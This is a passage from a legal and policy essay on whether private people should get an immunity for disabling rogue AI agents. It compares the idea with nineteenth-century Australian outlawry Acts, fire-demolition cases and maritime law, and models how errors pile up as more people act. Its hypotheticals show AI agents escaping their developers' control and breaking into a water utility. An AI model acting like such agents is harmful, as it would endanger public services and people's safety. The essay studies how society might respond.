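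These offences cover only what a person does using a computer. If the engineer had driven to the data centre and pulled out the server's power cable, she would probably not have committed any of them, although she might still have faced a trespass charge.

If the server were in the United States, she would also risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a system, so taking a server offline is damage even if its owner can switch it back on. The maximum sentence for a first offence of intentionally causing damage is normally one year, but it rises to ten if the damage affected a patient's treatment or could have done so. According to the Congressional Research Service, penalties under the section range from a year for simple trespass to life when intentional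 damage causes a death. The section exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not members of the public who are trying to help.

British law deals with the clinic even more directly. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person who impairs a computer without authority faces up to ten years in prison, even if the impairment is temporary. A newer offence, with a maximum of 14 years, covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to human welfare or create a significant risk of it. Such damage includes "disruption of services relating to health". If the act causes illness, injury or death, or a significant risk of serious harm of that kind, the maximum is life. The prosecution would have to prove that the engineer intended the damage or was reckless about it, and a network engineer could hardly claim not to know that customers often share servers. However,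 a jury might not regard six hours of disruption at one clinic as serious.

The hosting company and the clinic could also sue her. Under American law, anyone who suffers certain kinds of loss from a computer offence, including harm to medical care, can sue within two years. Australian and English courts have long allowed owners to sue people who interfere with their goods.

A sensible prosecutor might well not charge the engineer, but the engineer cannot know that when she has to decide, and her employer's lawyers would almost certainly tell her not to touch the server. In March 1865 the *Sydney Morning Herald* described a man who shot a bushranger as "a murderer by statute, but a deliverer in morals", and the engineer is in much the same position.

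The Australian Parliament has already exempted staff of three intelligence agencies, and defence officials, from "any civil or criminal liability" for certain computer operations. They must be doing their jobs properly and must reasonably believe that the effects will occur outside Australia. The exemption still applies if they are wrong about the location, whereas the 1865 Act did not protect people who made an honest mistake about the target. If they seriously damage a computer inside Australia, they or their agency must report it. A public licence could borrow most of this wording. The difference is that the government chooses, trains and supervises the people who hold the present exemption.

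### Emergency and defence of property

The engineer's best defence to the Australian charges is section 10.3 of the Criminal Code, which covers a "sudden or extraordinary emergency" and is available even on a charge of murder. *Sudden or extraordinary emergency*, the Attorney-General's Department's guide for lawyers, lists three things the engineer must reasonably believe: that there is an emergency, that committing the offence is the only reasonable way to deal with it, and that her conduct is a reasonable response.

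The engineer passes the first test easily, because an agent is breaking into a water utility. The second is harder, because if the agent were attacking only the university, she could have blocked it from the university's own network and cancelled any stolen passwords. Hugging Face did roughly this in July without touching anyone else's machines. Her case therefore depends on the other victims, and on whether she could have warned them in time. On the third test, a court would weigh the water supply against the clinic months later, with the help of expert witnesses, whereas she had a few minutes to decide.

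The department's guide accepts that under these tests, people must sometimes let harm happen when they could prevent it only by committing an offence. That is reasonable for most emergencies, since a looser rule would excuse people for breaking into others' property whenever they meant well, but it also means that a cautious person will often do nothing.

The Code's law on self-defence also covers people who protect property. The defence applies if a person believes her conduct is necessary to protect property from unlawful damage or interference, and if the conduct is a reasonable response to the circumstances as she sees them. This suits the engineer better, because the court starts from her view of events and the property can belong to somebody else. A court would first have to decide whether interference by software, which cannot commit a crime, is "unlawful". It would probably say yes,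 but the question adds to her uncertainty.

Neither defence stops the clinic from suing, because both remove only criminal responsibility. They also apply only in Australian courts. A settler who shot an outlaw in New South Wales had to satisfy the law of only one colony. An engineer in Sydney who disables a server in London could still be charged in Britain, because British law covers acts against computers in Britain wherever the person was at the time.

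### Burning cities

Courts have had to decide who pays when somebody destroys a stranger's property to prevent a larger disaster, and many of the best-known cases involve fires. On 24 December 1849, during a great fire in San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house and store blown up with gunpowder to stop the flames from spreading. The owners were still carrying out their goods and could have saved more if Geary had waited. The fire reached the site within minutes. The owners sued Geary for $65,000, and a trial court awarded them $7,500.

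In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California reversed the award. It held that a person who destroys a house in good faith, "under apparent necessity", to stop a fire does not have to pay for it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin". The decision did not depend on Geary's public office, because private people had the same right. But anyone who used it had to show the necessity clearly, and a person who tore down a house unnecessarily would have to pay.

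The engineer could try to rely on this case, but her position is weaker than Geary's. The court was satisfied that Surocco's house would have burned anyway, so the owners lost very little through Geary's act beyond the goods they might have saved. The clinic's records were in no such danger, and the doctors would probably have had no disruption that Sunday if the engineer had done nothing.

A mistake would make the engineer's position much worse. LexPlug's *Struve v. Droge* summarises another American case, in which a court made a defendant pay for damage done in the mistaken belief that a building was on fire, even if that belief was reasonable. Under that rule, an engineer who cut off the wrong server would have to pay for all the resulting damage, although an Australian criminal court might excuse her for the same mistake.

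An earlier fire case shows most clearly what an official declaration can change. In December 1835, the mayor of New York had warehouses blown up to stop a fire that had already burned hundreds of buildings. A state law allowed him to order the destruction of buildings he considered hazardous. The law provided compensation for the buildings' owners but not for the merchants whose goods were inside, so some of them sued the mayor personally in New Jersey. They lost in 1847, in *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington).

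Chief Justice Green held that even before the New York law, any citizen had the right to destroy buildings in a fire, but had to pay damages if he misjudged the need. The law let certain officials decide whether the need existed, and made their decision final. Justice Whitehead added that no official would take on such a duty if he could be ruined by the opinion of bystanders "grown much wiser after, than they were before, the transaction".

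A declaration of outlawry had a similar effect. Once a judge had declared Gilbert an outlaw, no jury could ask whether he was dangerous enough to justify shooting him without warning. But the mayor of New York had decided about particular buildings while the fire was burning, whereas the colonial judge decided once, about a man, and left every settler to choose when and where to shoot him. A declaration against an AI system would be more like the judge's, because it could establish in advance that the system was rogue, but not whether cutting off a particular server at a particular time was worth the harm to a clinic the court had never heard of.

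### Wrecked oil tankers

International law has a more careful model for this second decision. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and the British government eventually bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. In 1969 governments agreed the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (text on PacLII), which sets out when a coastal state may take such steps against a foreign ship outside its own waters. After an accident at sea, the state can take whatever measures are necessary against "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution, including destroying the ship. According to a summary by IMO, the UN's shipping agency, the convention took effect in 1975, and a 1973 protocol extended it to other harmful substances.

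The state must normally consult the country where the ship is registered before it acts, and notify anyone it knows to have an interest. In cases of extreme urgency, it can act first and notify them afterwards. Its measures must be proportionate to the threatened damage and stop once the danger is over. The treaty lists the factors to weigh: how large and probable the threatened damage is, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they will do.

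The likelihood of success matters much more for an AI system than it did for a bushranger. Killing Ben Hall was certain to stop him, but disabling one server might achieve nothing if the agent has copies on 50 others, and the clinic loses its records either way. If the engineer had good reason to think there were other copies, she would have found it much harder to justify what she did.

Under the treaty, a state has to pay only for damage caused by measures that go beyond what was reasonably necessary. If it sinks a tanker and the sinking was justified, it owes the owner nothing under the treaty. If the parties disagree about whether the state went too far, either side can take the dispute to conciliation and then to arbitration, and the state cannot insist that the owner first try the state's courts.

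All of this binds governments, which have lawyers, experts and money. The proportionality test would be a heavy burden for a private person with a few minutes to decide. A simpler version could require the engineer to check quickly what else was running on the server, choose a reversible measure, and tell the owner and the authorities at once.

### What an immunity would add, and who would pay

An engineer who reasonably believes she is stopping a disaster already has a fair chance of avoiding conviction in Australia. A new immunity would make her more certain of this before she acts, because she could rely on the official declaration instead of her own judgment that the system was dangerous. It could also protect her from being sued, which the existing criminal defences do not. A 2026 US bill on letters of marque would shield licensed private operators from liability, whereas an open licence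 would protect everyone.

The gap is therefore narrower than the one Stephen described, which weakens the case for a very broad immunity. In 1865 the legislators left only the question of whether the outlaw was armed. For an AI system, the equivalent condition might be that it is running and connected to a network, or that there are reasonable grounds to think so. An unused copy of the weights on a disk is more like an unarmed outlaw, and there should be time to ask a court about it. But this condition alone would let the engineer ignore the clinic. The immunity should also depend on whether her response was reasonable given what she knew at the time, even though this brings back some of the uncertainty the immunity was meant to remove.

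The immunity should also cover reasonable mistakes about the target. Otherwise, careful people will not use the licence, since no engineer can be completely sure which machine an agent is running on. But the immunity should not protect somebody who attacks a server because of a rumour.

An immunity only spares the engineer from having to compensate the clinic for its lost Sunday. If the law goes no further, the clinic bears the loss, roughly as the merchants in New York did. That is hard to defend here, because the clinic did nothing wrong and gained nothing in particular from the rescue of the water utility.

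The clinic's obvious claim is against the developer or operator that lost control of the agent. However, the clinic may not know who that is, just as Hugging Face did not know in July, and the company may be abroad or bankrupt. Section 7 of the 1865 Act suggests that the clinic could instead claim from the Treasury, with a court settling the amount if they disagreed. The Treasury could then try to recover the money from the company responsible.

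If the government never found the company, taxpayers would bear the loss, unless the law made the industry share it. Geary's lawyers suggested something similar in San Francisco, pointing to the old shipping rule that when a captain throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship, the owners of everything that survives contribute to the loss. A levy on AI developers and hosting companies would work similarly and give them a reason to keep their systems under control. It would have to compensate people whose computers were disabled by mistake as well as those, like the clinic, who shared a machine with the real target.

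## What happened to the ten declared outlaws

Judges in New South Wales and Victoria outlawed ten people under the Acts. All ten were dead within two years. Six died before they could be arrested and four were hanged. This apparent success was mostly the work of police, who dealt with eight of the ten. The settlers whom Chief Justice Stephen had wanted to protect from a murder charge dealt only with the Governor brothers, 35 years after his speech.

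The table starts from Eburn's list. Much of the detail about the earliest outlaws comes from White's *The Story of the Bushrangers*, a popular history of 1892 that reprints inquest evidence. Some dates are uncertain. Eburn dates the outlawry of Thomas Clarke and Patrick Connell to 31 May 1866, but Araluen Valley History's *The Clarke Bushrangers*, a local account sympathetic to both men, puts it about a week later. For the Governors, the Australian Dictionary of Biography gives 23 October 1900, the day of the Gazette notice, while Eburn dates Jimmy's outlawry three days earlier. Rowse's *Black bushranger brothers Jimmy and Joe Governor were hanged in 1901* gives 5 October, which may be the date of an earlier step in the procedure.

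The last column is a judgment about whether the pursuers would have been in real danger of conviction without the immunity.

| Outlaw | Declaration | Outcome | Who acted | Did they need the immunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Gilbert | 8 May 1865 | Died in a gunfight near Binalong, 13 May 1865 | Police | No, he had fired at them |
| John Dunn | 8 May 1865 | Capture around the end of 1865, execution in March 1866 | Police | Probably not, he was armed and running away |
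| Patrick Connell | 31 May 1866 | Died of a gunshot, 17 July 1866 | Police | Unclear |
| Thomas Clarke | 31 May 1866 | Capture on 27 April 1867, then execution | Police | No, he resisted and they took him alive |
| Ned Kelly | 15 November 1878 | Capture at Glenrowan, June 1880, then execution | Police | No, and it had lapsed |
| Joe Byrne | 15 November 1878 | Died of a gunshot at Glenrowan | Police | No, and it had lapsed |
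| Dan Kelly and Steve Hart | 15 November 1878 | Died in the siege at Glenrowan | Police, with some civilians | No, and it had lapsed |
| Jimmy Governor | 20 October 1900 | Capture on 27 October 1900, execution in January 1901 | Settlers | Probably not |
| Joe Governor | 20 October 1900 | Died of a gunshot, 31 October 1900 | A settler | Possibly, he had lost his rifle |

### Morgan and Hall

The legislators of 1865 were thinking mainly of Dan Morgan and Ben Hall, but neither man legally became an outlaw. According to Eburn, the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported Morgan's death on the same day as the royal assent. Even a declaration would not have helped Quinlan, the employee who shot Morgan at Peechelba, because Peechelba was in Victoria, where a New South Wales outlawry had no force.

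It is also doubtful that fear of a murder trial had kept settlers from attacking Morgan. White's *The Story of Australian Bushranging*, a later part of the same history, describes what Morgan did to a station owner named Vincent, who had told the police where to look for him. The police missed Morgan, and a few days later he rode up to the station. He made one of the shearers strap Vincent to a fence and gave Vincent five minutes to live. When Vincent's family begged for his life, Morgan let him choose between being shot and losing the woolshed. About eighteen shearers were there, and none resisted. The woolshed and the station store burned down, at a cost of about £1,600.

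An immunity would have protected those shearers from a court, but not from Morgan if they shot at him and missed.

Hall's death came closer to the Act. The Chief Justice's summons gave Hall, Gilbert and Dunn until Saturday 29 April to surrender to the gaoler at Goulburn. That day Sub-Inspector James Davidson left Forbes with five men and two trackers to look for them. His inquest evidence appears in *Ben Hall Shot Dead*, on the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. On the fifth evening the party found two hobbled horses in the scrub. They waited until daybreak on 5 May, when a man came out with a bridle. Davidson said he recognised Hall and called on him several times to stand. Hall ran, and the police fired about thirty shots. Hall was carrying three revolvers but had no chance to use them.

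The Act was already in force when Hall died, since the Chief Justice had issued the summons under it, although popular accounts often say otherwise, as does one of Eburn's footnotes. Hall was wanted for murder and had missed his date for surrender, but he had not been declared an outlaw, so the police who shot him had only the ordinary law to rely on. The declaration that the judge made on 8 May and the Governor proclaimed on 10 May named only Gilbert and Dunn.

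That was enough for the inquest jury, which returned a verdict of justifiable homicide, according to the telegrams in Papers Past's *Capture and Death of Ben Hall, the Bushranger*. Not everybody believed the police. Billy Dargin, an Aboriginal tracker who had fired at Hall himself, later said that Hall received most of his wounds while lying on the ground. White reports this but dismisses it by remarking that Aboriginal people do not always tell the truth, which is no reason to dismiss it. If Dargin was right, even a declaration of outlawry might not have covered all the shots, because the immunity applied only to the use of weapons in making a capture.

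### The outlaws of 1865 and 1866

On 12 May, two days after the proclamation, Gilbert and Dunn arrived at the house of Dunn's grandfather near Binalong. White is certain that the old man betrayed them, but not whether he wanted the reward or feared the new penalties for sheltering outlaws. Four constables closed in the next morning. The two men apparently got out through a window and ran for a creek, firing as they went. Gilbert took cover behind a tree and aimed at the constables, but his rifle misfired. Two of them shot at him as he fled along the creek bed. The senior constable swore that he had shouted "Gilbert, stand, and I'll spare your life". The jury found that the police had acted in the execution of their duty, a finding it could have made about the shooting of any armed robber who fired on them.

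Dunn escaped with a bullet in his leg and found work breaking horses in the far north-west of the colony. Police nearly caught him in early December 1865 but lost him after a six-mile chase. A few weeks later three troopers found him by accident while looking for an illegal liquor cart and another wanted man. Dunn ran from a hut with two revolvers. Trooper McHale called on him to stop, fired twice and missed, then shot him in the back. Dunn shot McHale in the thigh before the other two troopers overpowered him.

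Dunn escaped once more, from the police barracks at Dubbo, where the doctor had thought him close to death. Two days later a wood-carter, John Smith, met him in the bush, barefoot and leaning on a stick. Smith was the first private person known to have had a declared outlaw at his mercy, but Dunn had no gun, so the licence probably did not apply. Smith drove into town and told the police. At Dunn's trial, Stephen asked whether an outlaw could simply be brought up for sentence. The prosecutor doubted it and called his witnesses.

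The next two outlaws came from the Braidwood district in the south. A constable shot Patrick Connell dead seven weeks after the declaration, and the police shared a £300 reward. Araluen Valley History calls this legal murder but does not describe the shooting, so it is hard to know whether the constable needed the Act. Thomas Clarke lasted eleven months. In January 1867, after somebody had killed a party of special constables, leading residents of Braidwood met to demand lynch parties and the suspension of habeas corpus, the rule that makes the authorities justify holding a prisoner. The law had already allowed anyone to shoot Clarke, if he was armed, for seven months. At a meeting in nearby Araluen a few days later, the crowd applauded a speaker who questioned whether Clarke's gang had killed the constables.

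### Glenrowan

The Kelly gang spent nineteen months as outlaws. They robbed a bank at Euroa, in Victoria, and another at Jerilderie, in New South Wales, and then disappeared for more than a year. In June 1880 Joe Byrne murdered Aaron Sherritt. The gang then occupied the small railway settlement of Glenrowan and tore up the track beyond it, where a police train would have gone down an embankment. The schoolmaster, Thomas Curnow, stopped the engine running ahead of the train and warned the crew. The police surrounded the gang in a hotel.

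The Argus' *Destruction of the Kelly Gang*, published that Thursday, dates these events to Sunday and Monday, 27 and 28 June. Eburn dates the siege a day later. Victoria's Act had lapsed on the 26th, before either date.

The hotel was a single-storey wooden building with other people inside. A boy named Jones and a man named Martin Cherry died of gunshot wounds. A reporter who visited the ruins found the iron roofing full of bullet holes. One magistrate attributed the boy's death to an accident. Another inquired into Cherry's death and cleared all the police and civilians who had fired at the hotel. Nobody held an inquiry into the deaths of Dan Kelly and Steve Hart. Friends of the gang had threatened to prevent one, and the magistrate who was ready to hold it could not get transport. Another magistrate signed a certificate for the burials.

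Nobody can fairly blame the licence for the deaths of Jones and Cherry, since it had expired and the police were in charge. Even if it had still been in force, it would not have excused those deaths, because it allowed force only against the outlaw.

### Who shot Joe Governor

By October 1900 about 2,000 police, trackers and volunteers had joined the pursuit of the Governor brothers. The government had raised the reward from £200, and by 8 October it was offering £1,000 for each brother.

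John Wilkinson, a grazier of nearly 60, had land near Singleton, north of Sydney. On the night of Tuesday 30 October he noticed a fire in one of his paddocks and rode on to his brother George's house. Papers Past's *An Outlaw's Dash for Life* gives the longer account of what they did. The brothers set out at about midnight with one rifle between them and crawled to within about 30 yards of a man asleep by the fire. They concluded that he was Joe Governor. If they also had good reason to think he was armed, the Act allowed them to shoot him as he slept. They crawled away instead, because it was too dark to call on him to surrender and they had no cover if he fired back.

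At dawn John worked his way round through the scrub and came out within 15 yards of Joe, who was asleep. One of the brothers shouted to him to surrender, though the two newspaper accounts differ on which. Joe jumped up, grabbed for his rifle, missed it and ran. John chased him for about half a mile, firing and missing, then knelt, took aim and shot him through the back of the head. George had picked up Joe's rifle on the way.

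The first reports were more flattering to Wilkinson. Time Gents' *Caledonian Hotel Singleton* (2017), a blog post, reprints a report from 2 November in which Joe fired first and the two men exchanged seven shots. Wilkinson's own evidence at the inquest, in Papers Past's *The Black Outlaws*, contradicts this account. The jury decided that Wilkinson "was justified in shooting the outlaw" and praised both brothers for their courage.

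This death is the closest to what the legislators of 1865 had imagined, yet it fits their Act poorly. Joe was running away when Wilkinson killed him, and Wilkinson had seen him leave his gun behind. Wilkinson's best argument was that he had *found* Joe beside a loaded rifle, as the statute required, and that everything afterwards was part of one capture. He might have had a defence even without the Act, since the older rule allowed force against a fleeing felon who could not otherwise be caught, and Joe had been warned. Rowse writes that the declaration made the shooting legal. It certainly reduced Wilkinson's legal risk, but the verdict would probably have been the same without it. Joe was an Aboriginal man wanted for nine murders, and a Singleton publican later claimed that local people had struck matches on the soles of his corpse to light their pipes.

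Jimmy's capture four days earlier went much the same way, according to Papers Past's *The Black Fiends of New South Wales*. After somebody robbed John Wallace's camp at Bobin, near the north coast, Wallace gathered a party of local men. They surrounded a sleeping man they took for the robber and watched him until daylight, when one of them, Thomas Green, called on him to surrender. Jimmy ran for the creek, several of the men fired, and he fell with about forty shotgun pellets in him, most barely under the skin. He had lived mainly on honey for two weeks and was recovering from a bullet through the cheek that had knocked out five teeth. A hunter named Herbert Byers had fired it on 13 October, ten days before the proclamation, when the Act gave Byers no protection.

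### Did the licence shorten the pursuits?

Gilbert died three days after his proclamation. Settlers caught Jimmy Governor after four days and killed Joe after eight. Connell survived for about seven weeks, Dunn stayed free for more than seven months, Clarke for eleven months and the Kellys for nineteen. An average of these figures would mean little because the ten outlaws were the targets of only four pursuits, and gang members hid together and were often betrayed together. The governments also chose to outlaw people when they were already spending heavily on police and rewards, so the outlawry, the police or the rewards could have led to a quick capture.

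The closest available comparison is Jack Underwood, who took part in the first murders with the Governors but was never outlawed. According to Biber, civilians caught him eight days later and shared a reward of just £30. He had become separated from the brothers, which probably made him easier to catch.

Settlers had also killed bushrangers before the Act existed. In late 1863 they shot two members of Hall's gang, Burke and O'Meally, who were attacking their houses. Counting Morgan, private people killed three bushrangers in about eighteen months without any licence. In all the years the Acts were in force, they killed one and captured one. The comparison is a little unfair to the Acts, because the earlier settlers were under attack and could claim self-defence, while the licence was meant for people who came across an outlaw when he was not attacking anyone. But very few people seem to have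 used it that way.

The most distinctive feature of outlawry, the permission to shoot without warning, may never have been used. In the deaths of Gilbert and Joe Governor and the captures of Dunn and Jimmy Governor, the pursuers said that they had called on the man to stop or surrender. They may have exaggerated, since a coroner would want to hear that they had given a warning. But the Wilkinsons and the men at Bobin had a practical reason to wait for daylight, because it is hard to be sure whom you are shooting in the dark.

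White believed the Act had "undoubtedly" worked, but he credited the penalties for sheltering outlaws. Yet he also lists fifteen incidents, including mail robberies and murders, from two weeks of February 1866, ten months after the Act passed, to show that bushranging was still popular. In Victoria, The Argus thought the outlawry law had not appreciably affected the Kellys' sympathisers.

Rewards probably did more in 1865. The government paid £500 to Gilbert's informer. White says that the man who betrayed Hall received the same, but telegrams from the time report that Hall's reward was divided among the police and trackers, and they mention no informer. The two colonies and several banks eventually offered £8,000 for the Kelly gang, but The Argus judged that the offer achieved nothing until the authorities announced that they would soon withdraw it.

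Private people mostly supplied information. John Smith, Thomas Curnow and Dunn's grandfather each did more to end a pursuit than almost anyone who fired a gun, and none of them needed permission to kill. Hugging Face also lacked information in July 2026, and a reward for naming the company behind the agents might have helped it.

Better policing is the other serious explanation. One of Hall's companions described the bush in Hall's last weeks as "literally alive with police", and trackers could follow men whom ordinary troopers lost. NSW Police Force's *Public Enemy Number 1* credits the tracker Jimmy Landsborough with keeping a constable close behind the Governors for about a month. On 14 October 1900, more than a week before the outlawry took effect, Landsborough and the constable were lying in wait for the brothers in a hut on the Hastings River.

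The case for the licence therefore rests on the last week of October 1900, when settlers stopped both Governor brothers within days of the proclamation. The licence may have made the settlers readier to go out with guns. But the larger reward had been offered only about three weeks earlier, Jimmy was already hurt and hungry, and both groups of settlers faced an intruder close to home. None of the newspaper accounts of the two encounters mentions the Act as a reason for going.

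## What changes when anyone may act

John Wilkinson found Joe Governor because he noticed a fire in his own paddock, and no official would have thought to put him on a list of approved pursuers. With an open licence, the government doesn't have to guess who will be in the right place. But the licence also covers people who are careless or mistaken, and some who have motives of their own.

### The case for an open licence

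The person best placed to stop a rogue AI system may have no prior connection with it. The university engineer in the earlier example found the agent only because it had broken into her network. It could equally have been found by a technician at the water utility, or a hobbyist whose home server the agent was using to reach other machines. An agency choosing defenders in advance would pick large security firms, which might all be unable to see the machine involved.

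Getting permission also takes time. Even on an optimistic timetable, a court would need half a day to declare a target. If the engineer then had to apply for a personal licence, prove her qualifications and wait for an answer, the agent could spend another day or more inside the water utility.

The owner may be out of reach, like the hosting company in the example, or unaware of the problem, as OpenAI was for most of July 2026. A developer that knows may still hesitate, because shutting down a model it also sells costs money.

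A short list of approved defenders is also weak because an AI system could find out who is on it and concentrate on deceiving those few people or knocking their computers offline. It could hardly do that to the whole public.

All this would be close to decisive if ordinary people could do much about a rogue AI system. A farmer with a gun could have killed the bushranger Ben Hall, but very few people can cut off a stranger's server, and a fair number of those few work for the owner's competitors.

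### How the errors add up

To model simply what happens as more people use the licence, suppose that N people act independently. Each has a chance q of stopping the target and a chance e of hitting something else, such as the clinic's server. The chance that all of them fail to stop the target is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The expected number of wrongful acts is Ne.

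The table uses q = 0.0005 (one in 2,000) and e = 0.001 (one in 1,000). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| People acting | Chance of stopping the target | Expected wrongful acts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 39% | 1 |
| 10,000 | about 99% | 10 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

The benefit of authorising more people levels off because the target only needs stopping once, but the harm keeps growing. Going from 10,000 authorised people to 100,000 adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success and about 90 wrongful acts.

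The best size for the crowd depends on the stakes. If B is the harm that stopping the target would prevent and H is the harm done by one wrongful act, adding another person is worthwhile as long as q(1 − q)^N × B is greater than eH. The left side is the chance that this person succeeds where all the others have failed, multiplied by the benefit. The best crowd is about 7,800 people if B is 100 times H, and about 12,400 if B is 1,000 times H. A frightened government would probably want to authorise everybody, but a danger ten times as great justifies only about 60% more people.

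These figures assume that everyone acts before hearing whether anyone else has succeeded. If people act one at a time and stop at the first success, the average number who act cannot exceed 1/q, which is 2,000. The expected number of wrongful acts then stays below e/q, which is two, however many people hold the licence. So cancelling a declaration quickly may matter more than limiting who can use it, at least when a single success ends the danger.

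Skill also matters a great deal. Two hundred specialists, each with a 2% chance of stopping the target, would together succeed about 98% of the time. At the same error rate, they would commit 0.2 wrongful acts on average. This is the main argument for commissions limited to vetted firms.

The weakest assumption is that people make mistakes independently. People hunting a rogue AI system would read the same websites, and if one popular post gave the wrong address, thousands of them might attack it. The average could still be one wrongful act per thousand people, but many emergencies would produce few or no wrongful acts, and occasionally one would produce a mass attack on an innocent company.

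### The unilateralist's curse

The model includes only people who have already decided to act. Larger numbers also make it more likely that somebody will act when nobody should. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each judges the step separately and may misjudge it. A harmful step will be taken if even one member thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group.

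In one of their examples, many colonists in mid-nineteenth-century Australia were in a position to release rabbits into the wild. In 1859 a rich landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

In their mathematical version, each person's estimate is the true value of the step, V, plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is no greater than x. If V is negative, one person wrongly judges the step to be worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N people does so with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose that V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone then wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. In a group of people who are each equally likely to err, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

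Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members of a group could share their evidence, but this takes time, and they may not know who the other members are. They could each demand a wider margin of safety before acting. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if she estimates that the benefit exceeds the harm by at least one standard deviation of the error in her estimate. An engineer deciding alone at night whether to disable an AI system does not know how many other people are considering it, so she could not work out her margin. Members could instead let a vote or an institution decide, and accept the result even if they privately disagree.

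An official declaration is a remedy of this last kind. Without one, every engineer who notices a strange agent has to judge whether it is dangerous enough to attack, so the most alarmed engineer in the country decides. A declaration lets a court make that judgment once for everybody. If the court is wrong, though, an open licence makes things worse, because 10,000 people with a 99% chance of success will almost certainly disable a system that should have been left running.

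The remedy also works only within a country. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the same problem reappears among governments, and the government with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. This is another reason for a local judge to review a foreign declaration before anyone acts on it.

Even after a correct declaration, the engineer has two decisions to make. She has to decide whether the program in front of her is the system the court named. A good description in the declaration can help, but she still has to check the server herself, and mistakes of identity will still increase with the number of people searching. She also has to decide whether stopping the agent justifies cutting off the clinic. If 50 engineers find the same server and 49 leave it alone because of the patients, the fiftieth can still cut it off. The unilateralist's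 curse therefore still applies to each machine, even though the declaration has settled whether to stop the system.

Sometimes success depends on everybody holding back. A developer might be quietly locating every copy of its model to stop them all at once, and a stranger who acted early could reveal the operation. *The Unilateralist's Curse* treats this as the same problem in reverse, since any one person can spoil the plan. The authority that made the declaration would therefore need the power to suspend the licence for a few hours.

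Not everyone thinks the curse is a serious problem. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession in reply. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects every kind of agent.

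Both replies have some force, but they are weaker when the licence comes with an immunity. According to the original paper, the curse may do little damage, or even some good, where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone. Fear of prison is the main thing that discourages people from breaking into a stranger's server, and the immunity would remove that fear.

### The Bushranging Act of 1830

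New South Wales had already tried an open licence, with no declaration and no named target, while the colony was still largely a prison. According to Rusden's *History of Australia* (1897), the legislature introduced and passed the Bushranging Act on a single day, 21 April 1830. *The Bushrangers*, a 1915 newspaper series, reprints most of the Act, which let "any person whatsoever" seize without a warrant anybody they had reasonable cause to suspect of being an escaped convict, and take him to a magistrate.

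The prisoner then had to prove that he was free. If he could not, the magistrate could keep him in custody until somebody established who he was, or send him to Sydney, where officials could check the convict records. Anyone could also search a person they suspected of hiding a weapon. A person with a gun had to show a lawful reason for carrying it, and could go to prison for up to three years if he failed.

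The burden of proof fell hardest on people who had never committed a crime. Foster (2022), in *Protecting the Colony from its People*, explains that former convicts carried certificates of freedom, and convicts with permission to travel had some kind of pass. Free immigrants had no such papers, because the government had never needed to issue them any. Bushrangers could steal or forge a certificate, so they might pass a check that a newly arrived labourer failed. Requiring AI agents to carry digital credentials could go wrong in the same way. The agents attacking Hugging Face in July used real login credentials that they had found online, while a harmless program from a small university laboratory might have none.

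Two Supreme Court judges were among the people detained as suspected bushrangers. Foster repeats an account from a biography of the Chief Justice, Francis Forbes, in which Forbes was seized near his own property at Emu Plains and Justice James Dowling was detained in Sydney. Both men were embarrassed but could easily prove who they were. A labourer arrested in a remote district might spend weeks in a makeshift lock-up on a settler's land before a magistrate came by.

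Most constables were convicts, and the government shortened their sentences for catching bushrangers. According to Foster, they often detained people without reasonable grounds, in the hope of catching a real bushranger. Captain Williams of the Mounted Police wanted the law changed to stop constables from seizing free people "upon frivolous or vexatious motives". A bounty for each disabled copy of a rogue AI system would similarly tempt people to disable systems without reasonable grounds, unless the government paid only after confirming that the copy was genuine.

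Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests there were. Robert Stewart, the police magistrate at Campbelltown, believed that free people had suffered under the Act but could not find enough evidence to prove it. The Act was partly responsible for the lack of evidence, because it protected anyone who acted to further its aims and made a victim who sued and lost pay three times the defendant's costs. The 1834 version, *An Act to facilitate the Apprehension of transported Felons and Offenders*, applied the same penalty to a victim who dropped a case. The absence of any known mistaken killing under the 1865 Act is fairly good evidence by comparison, because a violent death usually led to an inquest, while a week in a settler's lock-up might leave no record.

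When the Act came up for renewal in 1834, Justice William Burton strongly opposed it. He accepted that a private person could already arrest someone they had good grounds to suspect of a serious crime. But the Act was an emergency measure for a colony full of convicts, and he thought it was no longer needed because the growing number of free settlers had improved the colony's character. Forbes defended the Act, and the legislature agreed with him. He argued that some of its most disputed clauses had precedents in the English Vagrancy Act of 1824 and that New South Wales faced "a more extensive local mischief". One Sydney magistrate wrote that "no honest man with bona fide purposes" could object.

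From 1834 the legislature allowed only the police and free people to make arrests. Anyone who refused to help could be fined up to five pounds, so the licence had become partly a duty. *An Act to further continue for a limited time an Act* of 1842 added a more useful safeguard. A magistrate now needed sworn evidence from a credible witness before sending a suspect to Sydney, unless the arrest had taken place in the Sydney police district. The legislature had not required any such evidence in the previous twelve years.

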